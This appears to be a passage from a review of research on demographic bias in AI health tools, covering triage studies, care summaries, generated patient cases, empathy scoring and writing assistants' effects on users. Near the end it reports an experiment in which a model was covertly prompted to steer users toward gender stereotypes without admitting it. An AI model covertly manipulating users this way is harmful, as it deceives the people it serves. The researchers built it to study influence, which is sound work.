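Doctors can often agree on how soon a patient needs care, whereas essay feedback has no single right answer. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage. A health tool under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triages when it recommends more. Under-triage is usually worse because it can delay life-saving treatment, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money. A tool can also treat groups unequally in the tests and referrals it suggests.

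### The same emergency with 32 patient descriptions

Mahmud Omar, lead author of the review of 24 medical studies mentioned earlier, also led a matched-prompt test at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 as *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. The team gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds without changing the clinical details. Nine language models then made recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, this produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six for each combination of case, background and model.

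The team compared the answers with those each model gave when the case had no background, and with a baseline that came from physicians. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) summarises the differences:

- **Urgency:** models directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care more often. They also recommended invasive procedures and mental health evaluations more often for these patients.
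- **Imaging:** models recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for high-income patients. Patients with low or middle incomes often got only basic tests or none.
- **Mental health:** models recommended an assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated.

These differences remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. However, with so many outputs, even small differences can be significant, so this result doesn't show how large the gaps in urgency and imaging are.

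The mental health figure compares the models' recommendations with physicians' view of what patients needed. If physicians thought that 10% of these patients needed an assessment, for example, the models recommended one for 60% to 70%. Part of that excess could arise because the models readily recommend assessments to anyone, which would not be a demographic skew. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the same figure as a comparison with other groups of patients. That would be much stronger evidence of skew, but the original study's abstract does not support that reading.

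A smaller study by some of the same researchers gives a better idea of the gap between patients. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases of digestive complaints, each with 33 different patient descriptions and once with none. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no description, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients. If a model referred 20% of patients with no description, an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise that to about 27%, which is a clear skew but far less than a sixfold one. An OpenAI model wrote the cases, and the team worded the questions only one way, so real cases or other wordings might produce different gaps.

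Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient about it. But a mental health referral can divert attention from a physical illness, and Omar's team judged that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences as large as those they found. The gap in imaging is harder to defend medically, because a patient's income does not affect whether a head injury needs a scan.

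The problem can persist in newer models. *New model, old risks* reports that, in a similar test, GPT-5 assigned higher urgency and less advanced testing to several historically marginalised groups. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, whatever the clinical details, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

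All of these studies tested language models directly. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product that advises the public on symptoms and on how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through its ordinary web page two days after the launch, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Omar was also on this team, so the contrast between the results is not due to rival groups of researchers.

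The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 resulting cases by changing four details:

- whether the patient was Black or white
- whether the patient was a man or a woman
- whether the patient passed on a misleading remark from someone else, such as a friend who thought it was nothing serious
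- whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance or transport

This gave 960 prompts, and the team ran each one once. ChatGPT Health, which then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, had to choose one of four levels of care: monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently decided the right level for each case. Half of the cases had only one right level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that were acceptable.

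The tool made serious mistakes whoever the patient was. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 answers about problems that patients could have monitored at home. But in separate tests of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

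Neither race nor sex had a significant effect. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and white patients in 14.3%. For each race, there were 112 answers about the 14 clear cases that needed care immediately or within two days, so these rates match 19 and 16 under-triaged answers, a difference of three.

### Four in eight against one in eight

The results look much more alarming for one case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and nauseous. Blood tests show diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that always requires emergency care. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency for one of the eight white versions of this patient and four of the eight Black versions. In one answer to a Black patient, it called some of the blood results "reassuring".

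Eight answers per group are too few to show whether race quadrupled the risk of being told to wait, which would make the tool dangerous for Black patients. If the tool were going to get five of the 16 answers wrong regardless of the patient's race, chance alone would split the mistakes at least as unevenly as four to one about 28% of the time. One more wrong answer for a white patient would have raised that group's rate from one in eight to one in four. Ramaswamy and colleagues also chose this case as an illustration from a larger set, and some cases in any large set will look lopsided by chance.

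This one case also accounts for the entire racial gap in the study. Without it, each race would have 15 under-triaged answers. The other emergency cases were a weak test of the effect of race, because the tool nearly always made the same choice in each. It under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and it got the ketoacidosis case right every time when the patient described only symptoms. A patient's race is most likely to affect the advice when the tool's choice is uncertain, and this test included very few such cases.

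The four-to-one split may still not have been luck. Running the ketoacidosis case about 20 times for each race would probably be enough to detect a gap that large. If the gap persisted, it would show a problem with only that case, and the team would need to test many other borderline emergencies to find out whether the problem was general.

### Why a null result does not show equal treatment

A null result does not rule out a gap too small for the test to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that their data are compatible with true gaps from about −8 to +14 percentage points. At the low end, the tool would under-triage Black patients less often than white patients. At the high end, it would wrongly tell an extra 14 of every 100 Black patients with urgent problems to wait, which no health service would consider equal treatment.

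The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its results section correctly states that the data do not allow "definitive conclusions about demographic equity". But its discussion section describes the tool as resistant to the demographic biases found in general-purpose models, and suggests that OpenAI may have added safeguards. OpenAI may well have done so, but these data provide almost no evidence for it.

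To show equal treatment, researchers would need to set the largest acceptable gap in advance, and then show that the whole range of plausible gaps fell within that limit. If the limit were 3 points in either direction, this would take around 13 times as many independent cases, or roughly 190 urgent cases instead of 14.

The test could detect some larger effects. When the patient mentioned a misleading remark, the share of borderline cases in which the advice shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, which was clearly significant. A very large effect of race on borderline cases is therefore less likely, but smaller ones remain possible. The effect of insurance, transport or work problems was as uncertain as that of race. Patients with such problems could have had from about an eighth to almost twice the odds of under-triage of other patients.

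A tool could also ignore race and still serve some groups worse. Adding test results and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because it stopped sending people with minor problems to the doctor. People who see a doctor regularly are more likely to have such results to type in. In this study, they would have received more accurate advice about minor problems but not about emergencies, where the added findings did not help.

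### Physicians as a comparison

Omar et al. and Ramaswamy et al. both had physicians determine what care a case required. But changing how a case is described can change what a sensible doctor would advise. A patient who says "some chest pain" may sound less ill than one who says "chest pain", so a model that treats them differently may be responding to a real difference in the symptoms.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, addressed this by having physicians judge the altered cases as well. They started with 1,954 cases from medical exams, teaching material, a medical forum on Reddit and messages from cancer patients. GPT-4o rewrote the cases in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added emphasis such as "really" and "very" (a "colourful" tone), or added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" (an "uncertain" tone).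 The team changed the tone only in cases that included a patient's own message. The gender tests excluded cases that mentioned topics such as pregnancy or prostate cancer.

Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience judged 671 of the cases, with three physicians for each version. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, should come in for a visit, and needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Five models answered the same questions. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of physicians' answers for the original version.

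On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each scored just under 90%. DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 78.1%, and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, scored 74.2%. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

The most useful results come from the cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost or gained on these cases, averaged over the three questions.

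| | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −1.4 | −2.1 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −9.5 | −11.4 | −14.8 | −16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −13.9 | −15.8 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen lost more accuracy from a change of tone than from a change of gender. GPT-4o's largest drop was on whether the patient needed a visit, where an uncertain tone reduced its accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%. DeepSeek lost an average of 22.5 points on the same question across the four changes. The paper's summary gives 12.5, but its detailed results and overall average are consistent only with the higher figure. MedGemma was the steadiest model, but it scored well below the roughly 84% it would have achieved by always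 giving the most common answer.

Rewording a patient's message could lead the models to recommend more care or less. One person described stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests. All five models agreed when given the original message, but all five recommended a test or other resource when given a more hesitant version. In another case, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. The physicians thought the patient needed both a visit and a test, but four of the five models recommended neither when the message mentioned "some difficulty" and asked if this was "likely" a side effect.

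### How much the comparison proves

The physicians in the table look steady partly because Gourabathina and colleagues kept only cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change between versions. This excluded 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the type of change made to the case. Much of the variation in the excluded cases was probably ordinary disagreement between doctors, because no physician saw two versions of the same case.

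The comparison on gender is fairer when all cases are included. Physicians' accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points when the patient's gender was swapped or removed. Llama's fell by the same amount, GPT-4o's by 3.4 points, Qwen's by 10.4 and DeepSeek's by 15.0. The physicians' votes helped set the right answers for the original cases, which raised their starting score and probably exaggerated their fall. Even so, the claim that models are more sensitive to gender than physicians are is convincing for Qwen and DeepSeek and much less so for Llama and GPT-4o.

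DeepSeek lost about 14 points whichever of the four changes the team made, which suggests that it may have been reacting to any edit rather than to the specific change. A set of harmless rewordings would help to separate these two explanations, as Yang and colleagues argued about matched prompts in general, but this study did not include one.

A fall in accuracy after a gender swap doesn't show which gender fares worse. To find out, the team compared cases originally about women with cases originally about men. Most gaps were not significant. MedGemma was less accurate on whether the originally female patients needed a visit, which the team calls a female disadvantage. However, it was still less accurate on the same cases after the swap, when the text described those patients as men. If gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. It is more likely that the women's cases were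 harder for MedGemma.

The ten physicians are a better comparison group than the 36 medical students in the team's earlier work, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). The students' agreement with one another was modest (0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the physicians reached 0.80 to 0.87. But doctors can share a bias that their agreement would not reveal. The physicians also had to answer yes or no from a written case, whereas in a clinic they would ask the patient more questions.

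### Why tone matters for equity

Some patients describe their symptoms confidently, while others hedge because they are anxious, unsure of the language or used to doctors dismissing them. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their changes of tone partly because earlier research had linked such language to underrepresented groups of patients and to poorer care. As with dialect and spelling, a tool that gives worse advice to people who hedge will disadvantage any group that hedges more often, even if the tool has no information about which group a user belongs to.

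The study does not show that this happens to any particular group, because GPT-4o added the hedges and intensifiers to existing messages and the results don't show how women, recent immigrants or any other patients write. The size of any harm would also depend on how much groups differ in how they write. Suppose 40% of messages from one group and 20% from another are hesitant, and hesitancy lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points. The average gap between the groups would be only 1 point, although each person who got the wrong advice could still suffer serious harm. Hesitancy also led to too much care in some cases and too little in others, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show whether a group would get more care or less.

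The evidence for women is more direct. In an earlier study from the same MIT group, changes unrelated to the medical condition were more likely to alter the advice for female patients. MIT News reports that models wrongly advised a higher percentage of women not to seek care, as judged by human doctors. This finding shows which group is harmed and in what direction, which the tone results in *Sense and Sensitivity* do not.

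### Why the three studies differ

The three studies tested different things, which may be why their results appear to disagree. Omar's team found widespread skews, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, and Gourabathina and colleagues found large effects of tone and, in some models, of gender.

| | Omar's emergency study | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Gourabathina and colleagues |
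|---|---|---|---|
| System | Nine language models | ChatGPT Health, on a version of GPT-5 mini | Five language models, including GPT-4o |
| What changed | 32 backgrounds, including race, income, housing and sexuality | Black or white, man or woman | Patient's gender, tone of the text |
| Advice tested | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental health | Urgency | Home care, visits, tests and referrals |
| Number of cases | 1,000 | 60, of which 14 bear on under-triage by race | 1,954, of which physicians judged 671 |

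The ChatGPT Health test did not cover many of the areas where Omar's study found skews. It included no homeless, LGBTQIA+ or wealthy patients, and it did not require separate decisions on scans or mental health referrals. A tool could send rich and poor patients to the doctor equally quickly but recommend a scan only to the rich ones.

The two studies overlap on race and urgency, where their results do not contradict each other. Models in Omar's study directed Black patients to urgent care more often. If ChatGPT Health did the same, it would under-triage Black patients less often than white patients, which is possible within the range of −8 to +14 points. The 14 cases in the later test were too few to confirm or refute the earlier finding.

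The product may also account for some of the difference. OpenAI built ChatGPT Health for medical questions, and the product's instructions or extra training could suppress skews that appear in a bare model. The GPT-5 results show that a newer model alone was not enough to remove them, although ChatGPT Health runs on a different model. To separate the effects of the model and the product, researchers would need to run the same cases through ChatGPT Health and the bare model behind it.

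The results on tone don't contradict either of the other studies. Ramaswamy and colleagues used one standard prompt, so they could not detect whether the patient's way of writing affected the advice. The closest thing they tested was the misleading remark from a friend, which did change the advice in borderline cases. But that remark contains information, even if it is bad information, whereas "I think" and "really" contain hardly any. A tool might therefore pass a test of racial labels and still give different advice to two patients with the same symptoms because one sounds less sure.

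## Care plans, record summaries and emotional support

A care plan, a summary of someone's records or a reply to a person in distress is harder to check than advice on how soon to see a doctor. The text as a whole can understate a problem, omit it or give the wrong cause for it, even when each sentence is reasonable.

### Nursing plans for an angry patient

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, had GPT-4 write nursing plans for a single scenario in which a nurse fails to find a vein for a heart patient's intravenous infusion, and the patient gets upset and insults the nurse. The team varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, which gave 96 profiles, and generated 100 plans for each. Two researchers then recorded which of eight themes appeared in each of the 9,600 plans.

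Nearly every plan covered communication and emotional support, but whether a plan covered other themes depended on the patient. The table shows how many times as likely a theme was to appear in one group's plans as in its comparison group's, after adjusting for the other details.

| Patient | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | Family support (1.62), pain and medication (1.33) | Nurse training (0.78) |
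| Rural | Family support (1.23) | Nurse training (0.78) |
| Female | Changes to the surroundings (1.14) | Nurse training (0.86), safety management (0.90) |
| Less educated | Family support (1.10) | |
| Low income | | Changes to the surroundings (0.90) |

Some of these differences are defensible, since an older patient may depend more on relatives. But where a patient lives doesn't affect whether a nurse needs more practice at finding veins.

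Two senior cardiology nurses then scored 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The average score was 4.47. The next table gives the adjusted differences in points. Those smaller than 0.09 were not significant.

| Comparison | Completeness | Applicability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban minus rural | +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Low minus middle income | +0.33 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Male minus female | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.34 |

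Plans for urban patients were more complete and easier to apply, but scored slightly lower on safety. The safety result is weak because its p-value was 0.048 and the team made 24 such comparisons, of which about one would fall below 0.05 by chance.

Bai and colleagues conclude that plans for socially advantaged groups were less safe, and suggest that longer, richer plans leave more room for error. Their other results don't fit this well. Plans for high-income patients were no less safe than those for middle-income patients, and plans for men were clearly safer than those for women. The gap between men and women, 0.34, is the largest in the table and much harder to attribute to chance than the others. It may arise because GPT-4 included safety management more often when the angry patient was a man.

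The high scores for low-income patients are also evidence against the simple claim that poorer patients get worse plans. The team suggests that GPT-4 gave these patients shorter, more directive plans, which the nurses found easier to use, but did not test this. The paper does not report whether the nurses could tell which kind of patient a plan was for, so their own expectations may have affected the scores. The 9,600 plans give precise results for only one scenario, and the results could differ for a patient with diabetes or one who is dying.

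### The same care record for a man and a woman

Language models can summarise the long notes that social workers write about the people they assess. According to Local Government Lawyer, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether such summaries depend on the person's gender.

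The records came from a London authority and were real descriptions of older people's needs. Rickman removed those that would make little sense with the gender changed, such as ones mentioning a mastectomy, and had Llama 3 write a gender-swapped version of each remaining record. 617 pairs remained after checks that both versions had the same number of sentences and words. Four models summarised both versions of each record at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019.

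Gemma showed the largest differences. The table counts some of the words that differed significantly in its summaries.

| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary with a statement that the text described her care needs, whereas it began a man's with the needs themselves. The extra statement uses up space in a short summary. One summary described a man as having been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", which became "subsequent health complications" when the patient was a woman. Another described a man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the female version described the patient as independent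 "despite her limitations".

Across all of Gemma's summaries, words about physical health were about 5% more common for men, and words about mental health 8% more common. These differences arose mainly because the summaries left information out. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the record.

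The study also shows that sentiment scores can be misleading. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women on both of the measures Rickman used, but this does not necessarily mean it treated women more favourably, because a care summary may score as more positive when it mentions fewer illnesses. Rickman had rejected a third measure because it scored the original records differently when only the gender differed.

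Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or the use of any single word. A second test on about 400 artificial records gave the same result for Llama 3 and again found differences in Gemma. BART and T5 fell between Llama 3 and Gemma. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men. It also once included a sentence about unwise decisions in a woman's summary but not in the matching man's.

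### From a milder summary to less care

Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager without time to read years of notes may judge that need from a summary. If the summary mentions "healthcare needs" where the record describes a serious fall and a broken bone in the neck, the manager may give the case lower priority or approve fewer hours of help. The summary may also become part of the record that the next social worker reads.

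This chain of events is plausible, but Rickman did not observe any care decisions. A social worker who visits the woman would probably notice her injuries, although Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect a visit to undo the first impression entirely. A direct test would give social workers one version of each summary and compare how much care they recommend.

The study also tested the models on their own, rather than the products that councils buy, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemma. In a statement from LSE, the university where Rickman works, Rickman describes the problem as specific to one model and calls for bias testing of all such systems. The contrast with Llama 3 supports this view, since the two models are similar in size and age but behaved very differently. A council therefore can't infer how its own tool behaves from a test of another.

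### Comparing invented patients with real ones

Text can also leave out whole groups of people. Medical teachers use language models to write practice cases, and a student who reads hundreds of them learns what a typical patient looks like. Matched prompts can't detect a skew here, because the request names only a disease. Researchers instead compare the patients a model invents with the real population:

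gap = share of a group in the generated cases − share of that group among real patients.

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the demographics of patient cases generated by three Chinese models with national survey data. They requested 9,000 cases of hypertension, diabetes and hepatitis B, of which 8,289 were usable. Men make up 42.4% of people with hypertension in China but 79.2% of the hypertension patients in Ernie's cases. A student who learned from these cases would wrongly conclude that most people with hypertension are men.

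The models differed widely on other traits, as the table of percentages shows.

| Group | Real patients | Ernie | Qwen | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minorities, hypertension | 10.3 | 1.5 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Ethnic minorities, diabetes | 7.5 | 2.1 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Low education, hypertension | 79.5 | 90.9 | 17.8 | 33.3 |
| Low education, diabetes | 45.5 | 84.1 | 14.9 | 27.0 |
| Low income, hypertension | 78.5 | 94.8 | 43.9 | 73.6 |
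| Low income, diabetes | 43.2 | 61.1 | 13.2 | 23.1 |

Qwen and Baichuan consistently over-represented people with high incomes and more education, but Ernie under-represented them for hypertension and diabetes. The paper's abstract leaves out this exception and describes the over-representation as consistent across the models.

A model can produce a demographic gap even if it has learned the correct figures for a disease. About nine in ten Chinese people with hypertension are Han, so a model that always wrote the most typical patient would never write a minority patient. Low randomness makes this more likely, and Baichuan, which wrote no minority patients, ran at the lowest temperature of the three models. Whatever the cause, students working with such cases would never meet a minority patient.

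National figures are also a debatable target. A teacher might want more minority patients than a random sample would contain, to give students practice with them, and by that standard Qwen's 20% could be an advantage. The measure works best for finding large, unintended distortions. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* applied it to artificial health records for 20 diseases and found that all seven models tested got the sex ratio significantly wrong for 14 of the diseases.

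A model that does badly on this measure can still do well with matched prompts. Liu and colleagues also gave the three models 19 fixed cases and changed only the patient's details. Ernie greatly overrepresented men in the text it generated, but these changes significantly altered how highly it ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in only 5 cases, compared with 11 each for Qwen and Baichuan.

### Scoring empathy

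Many people now turn to chatbots when they are anxious or lonely, and a reply can be safe and accurate but cold. Most studies of empathy use a scheme that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020. It gives a reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three dimensions:

- **Emotional reaction:** "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong.
- **Interpretation:** "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
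- **Exploration:** "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

Researchers usually train a small model to assign these scores, which describe the wording of a reply, not how users would rate it.

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), an early study, applied the scheme to replies to mental health posts on Reddit. The team first had GPT-4 guess each poster's race, which it did from clues such as a mention of knotless braids. Its guesses matched those of a human checker for 94 of 100 posts. This shows that GPT-4 could infer race, but not that it did so when it later wrote the replies.

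GPT-4's replies to Reddit posts apparently by Black authors scored 2% to 15% lower for empathy than its replies to white authors or authors of unknown race, depending on the prompt. Its replies to Asian authors scored 5% to 17% lower. Replies from Reddit users had similar gaps, with average empathy scores of 0.447 for Black authors, 0.439 for Asian authors and 0.503 for white authors, so GPT-4's gaps were not clearly worse than people's. Two clinical psychologists who compared 50 replies judged GPT-4's emotional reactions much warmer than those of the Reddit users.

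The gaps may not be due to race, because the posts were not matched. Black and white authors may have written about different problems, and only 47 posts were by white authors. To isolate race, the team took 11 neutral posts and added a statement such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or a hint such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's average scores then stayed between 0.47 and 0.55, with no consistent disadvantage for Black authors. A test on 11 posts could easily miss a modest effect. But the result suggests that much of the gap came from what people wrote about, although Black users with those problems would still have received the less warm replies.

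The automatic scores are also doubtful. The published averages imply that the classifier scored GPT-4's replies close to zero for interpretation, but the two psychologists gave the GPT-4 replies they read 0.75 and 0.93 for it. A classifier that misses most of one kind of empathy could also miss a difference in it between demographic groups, or produce a false one.

### Combining age, gender and culture

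Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, extended the method to 315 user descriptions, which gave some or all of the user's age, gender and cultural region (one of eight). They tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 300 short accounts of real emotional experiences. The models named the emotion in one task and wrote a reply in the other.

For the first task, the team looked up each emotion word in a dictionary that rates its intensity on eight basic emotions. "Angry" has 0.824 for anger, while "ashamed" has none and 0.719 for sadness. The shift for a group is the average rating with the group mentioned minus the average without it. When the user came from a "Confucian" culture, Llama 3's anger rating fell by about 0.04, which is what would happen if it changed "angry" to "ashamed" in one account out of 20. (One passage in the paper puts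 the fall at 0.40, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.)

The effect of a demographic detail often depended on the rest of the description. When the only detail was that the user was over 55, Llama 3's exploration score fell by 0.667, a third of the scale. When the description could also include gender and culture, the average effect of being over 55 was −0.003. Tests of one trait at a time may therefore poorly predict how a model responds to a user whose profile contains several.

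The replies also used stereotypes. For example, "filial" and "piety" were typical of replies to Confucian users. But the prompts practically required this by asking for a response based on the user's "description and identity". The study measures how models tailor their sympathy when told to, and few real users would introduce themselves as belonging to a Confucian culture.

Some tests have found no gender gap. *The Biased Oracle*, a 2025 study of how models explain diagnoses, found that neither Claude nor GPT showed significantly different empathy towards men and women, although each model rated its own text. Empathy did differ between explanations for patients with a high-school education and those for patients with medical training, but these groups may reasonably want different things from an explanation.

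### Kind replies that blame the user's identity

More recent work suggests that a higher empathy score is not always better. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 50 real counselling questions to ChatGPT 5.3, three times each. ChatGPT brought up the writer's identity in at least one of the three answers for 39 questions when the writer mentioned being gay, bisexual or transgender, compared with 2 when the writer mentioned being straight. The practical advice was mostly the same. But ChatGPT told one man who asked why he could no longer laugh that many gay men use humour as a social shield, which had nothing to do with his question.

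Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested six models on more than 1,300 posts by people in distress, most of whom had mentioned suicide or self-harm. They added one sentence to each post, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White". The models recognised the risk of suicide and offered crisis contacts at almost the same rate whichever sentence was added.

The replies differed more in how they explained the writer's distress. In the two sets of posts about suicide and self-harm, 4.6% and 8.7% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies attributed the distress to a marginalised identity, although the post made no such connection. The rates were 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities, and highest for immigrants, at 14% and 34%. In response to a post about worries over paying the rent, the reply mentioned "financial worries" when the writer was white and "your immigration status" when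 the writer was an immigrant. Phi-4-mini's replies almost never made such a connection. A model judge identified these cases, and a researcher who checked 50 of its decisions disagreed with one.

Such a reply could score well for empathy, because the standard scheme gives credit for interpreting the writer's feelings whether or not the post supports the interpretation. Goel and colleagues did not score their replies this way, so the effect on published scores is unknown. Discrimination does cause distress, and some immigrants would feel understood by a reply that mentioned their status. But the model had no evidence that this writer was one of them, and it could have asked.

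## Effects on the people who use these systems

Suppose a feedback tool corrects one pupil's grammar and another's argument because of a label in the school's records. An audit can establish that the comments differ. Whether the first pupil writes a weaker essay as a result is a separate question, since the pupil may ignore the comments or get better ones from a teacher. A third question is whether pupils with the label end up worse off than their classmates. This can happen even when everyone gets the same text, if the text suits some readers better or replaces something that one group relied on.

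Nearly all the evidence so far concerns bias in the generated text rather than its effects on people. The audits of tutors used simulated students, and no one checked whether the altered care summaries changed decisions about care. Far fewer researchers have shown people AI text and measured the effects, and most of them studied writing assistants.

### What people write

In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023), Wambsganss, Su and colleagues had 231 participants review business plans in German. One group of 52 students did this in a university course, with tips from older software on things like sentence length. The team recruited the other four groups online. One of these wrote without help (40 people), and the other three received suggested sentences from GPT-2 (50), GPT-3 (44) or GPT-3.5 (45).

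The main measure compares how often each word w appears near male terms and near female ones:

bias(w) = log[P(w | male) / P(w | female)].

A score of zero means w is equally typical of both. The average score was 0.07 for people who wrote without help and between −0.10 and 0.12 for the groups with suggestions. None of the differences was significant.

This result is little evidence of what a biased assistant would do, because the team found no bias in the suggestions either. Internally, GPT-2 linked men's names with careers much more than women's, but this link did not appear in the sentences it suggested. Gender was also unlikely to matter much in the task, because the online groups were reviewing a plan for a ski instruction business. Scores varied so much from person to person that, with 40 to 50 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a shift of less than about 0.3.

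In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied people writing with an assistant that the team had deliberately made biased. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, based on a short biography. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. The team randomly assigned students to write alone, with Llama 3.3 70B under a neutral system prompt, or with the same model under a prompt to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs without admitting it. They had first confirmed that the steering prompt produced biased essays when the model wrote alone.

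A classifier then labelled each sentence of the students' essays as agentic (about achievement) or communal (about warmth). The last column of the table gives the share of essays that recommended a job in which more than 60% of American workers are the same gender as the graduate.

| Help | Agentic sentences, male graduate (%) | Agentic sentences, female graduate (%) | Stereotypical job (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
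| None | 75.0 | 63.2 | 45.0 |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6 | 64.4 | 39.0 |
| Biased assistant | 72.3 | 48.1 | 71.4 |

The biased assistant changed what students wrote about women but had little effect on what they wrote about men. Of the essays about women, 70% recommended a mostly female job when students used the biased assistant, compared with 15% when they used the neutral one. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated their assistant's influence on their recommendations slightly lower than users of the neutral assistant rated theirs.

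The evidence is stronger for the job recommendations than for the wording. Students who wrote alone described men as more agentic than women by about 12 percentage points, and the gap was 24 points among those who used the biased assistant. This increase could be due to chance, since the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.09, but the gap was clearly larger than with the neutral assistant. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce stereotyping. However, the drop from 45% to 39% was far from statistically significant, and users of the neutral assistant recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60% of both male and female graduates.

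The experiment supports the second claim, that text can affect the person who reads it, but the prompt was far more blatant than anything a company would knowingly use. The students were also writing about someone else. Hossain and colleagues write that students may "unknowingly internalize" stereotypes, but they measured essays, not beliefs. They do cite work by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on social issues, often without their noticing.

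Smaller nudges seem to have less effect. For *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) built a phone keyboard that suggested up to three next words, and 414 people each used it to finish seven short stories. Some participants saw no suggestions. For the others, the suggested words matched a stereotype in some stories (a male doctor) and contradicted it in others (a female doctor).

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference to the characters' gender, perhaps because people already wrote stereotypical characters without them. Unaided, they wrote about 15 male presidents for every female president and about six male doctors for every female doctor. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Counter-stereotypical suggestions reduced the ratios to 2.4 men per woman for presidents and 1.2 for doctors. Men remained more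 common because people often rejected the suggested words. The team estimated that a keyboard would have to suggest a woman in 52% of detective stories for women to make up 26% of the finished detectives, which matches their share of American detectives.

### Suggestions that suit some writers better

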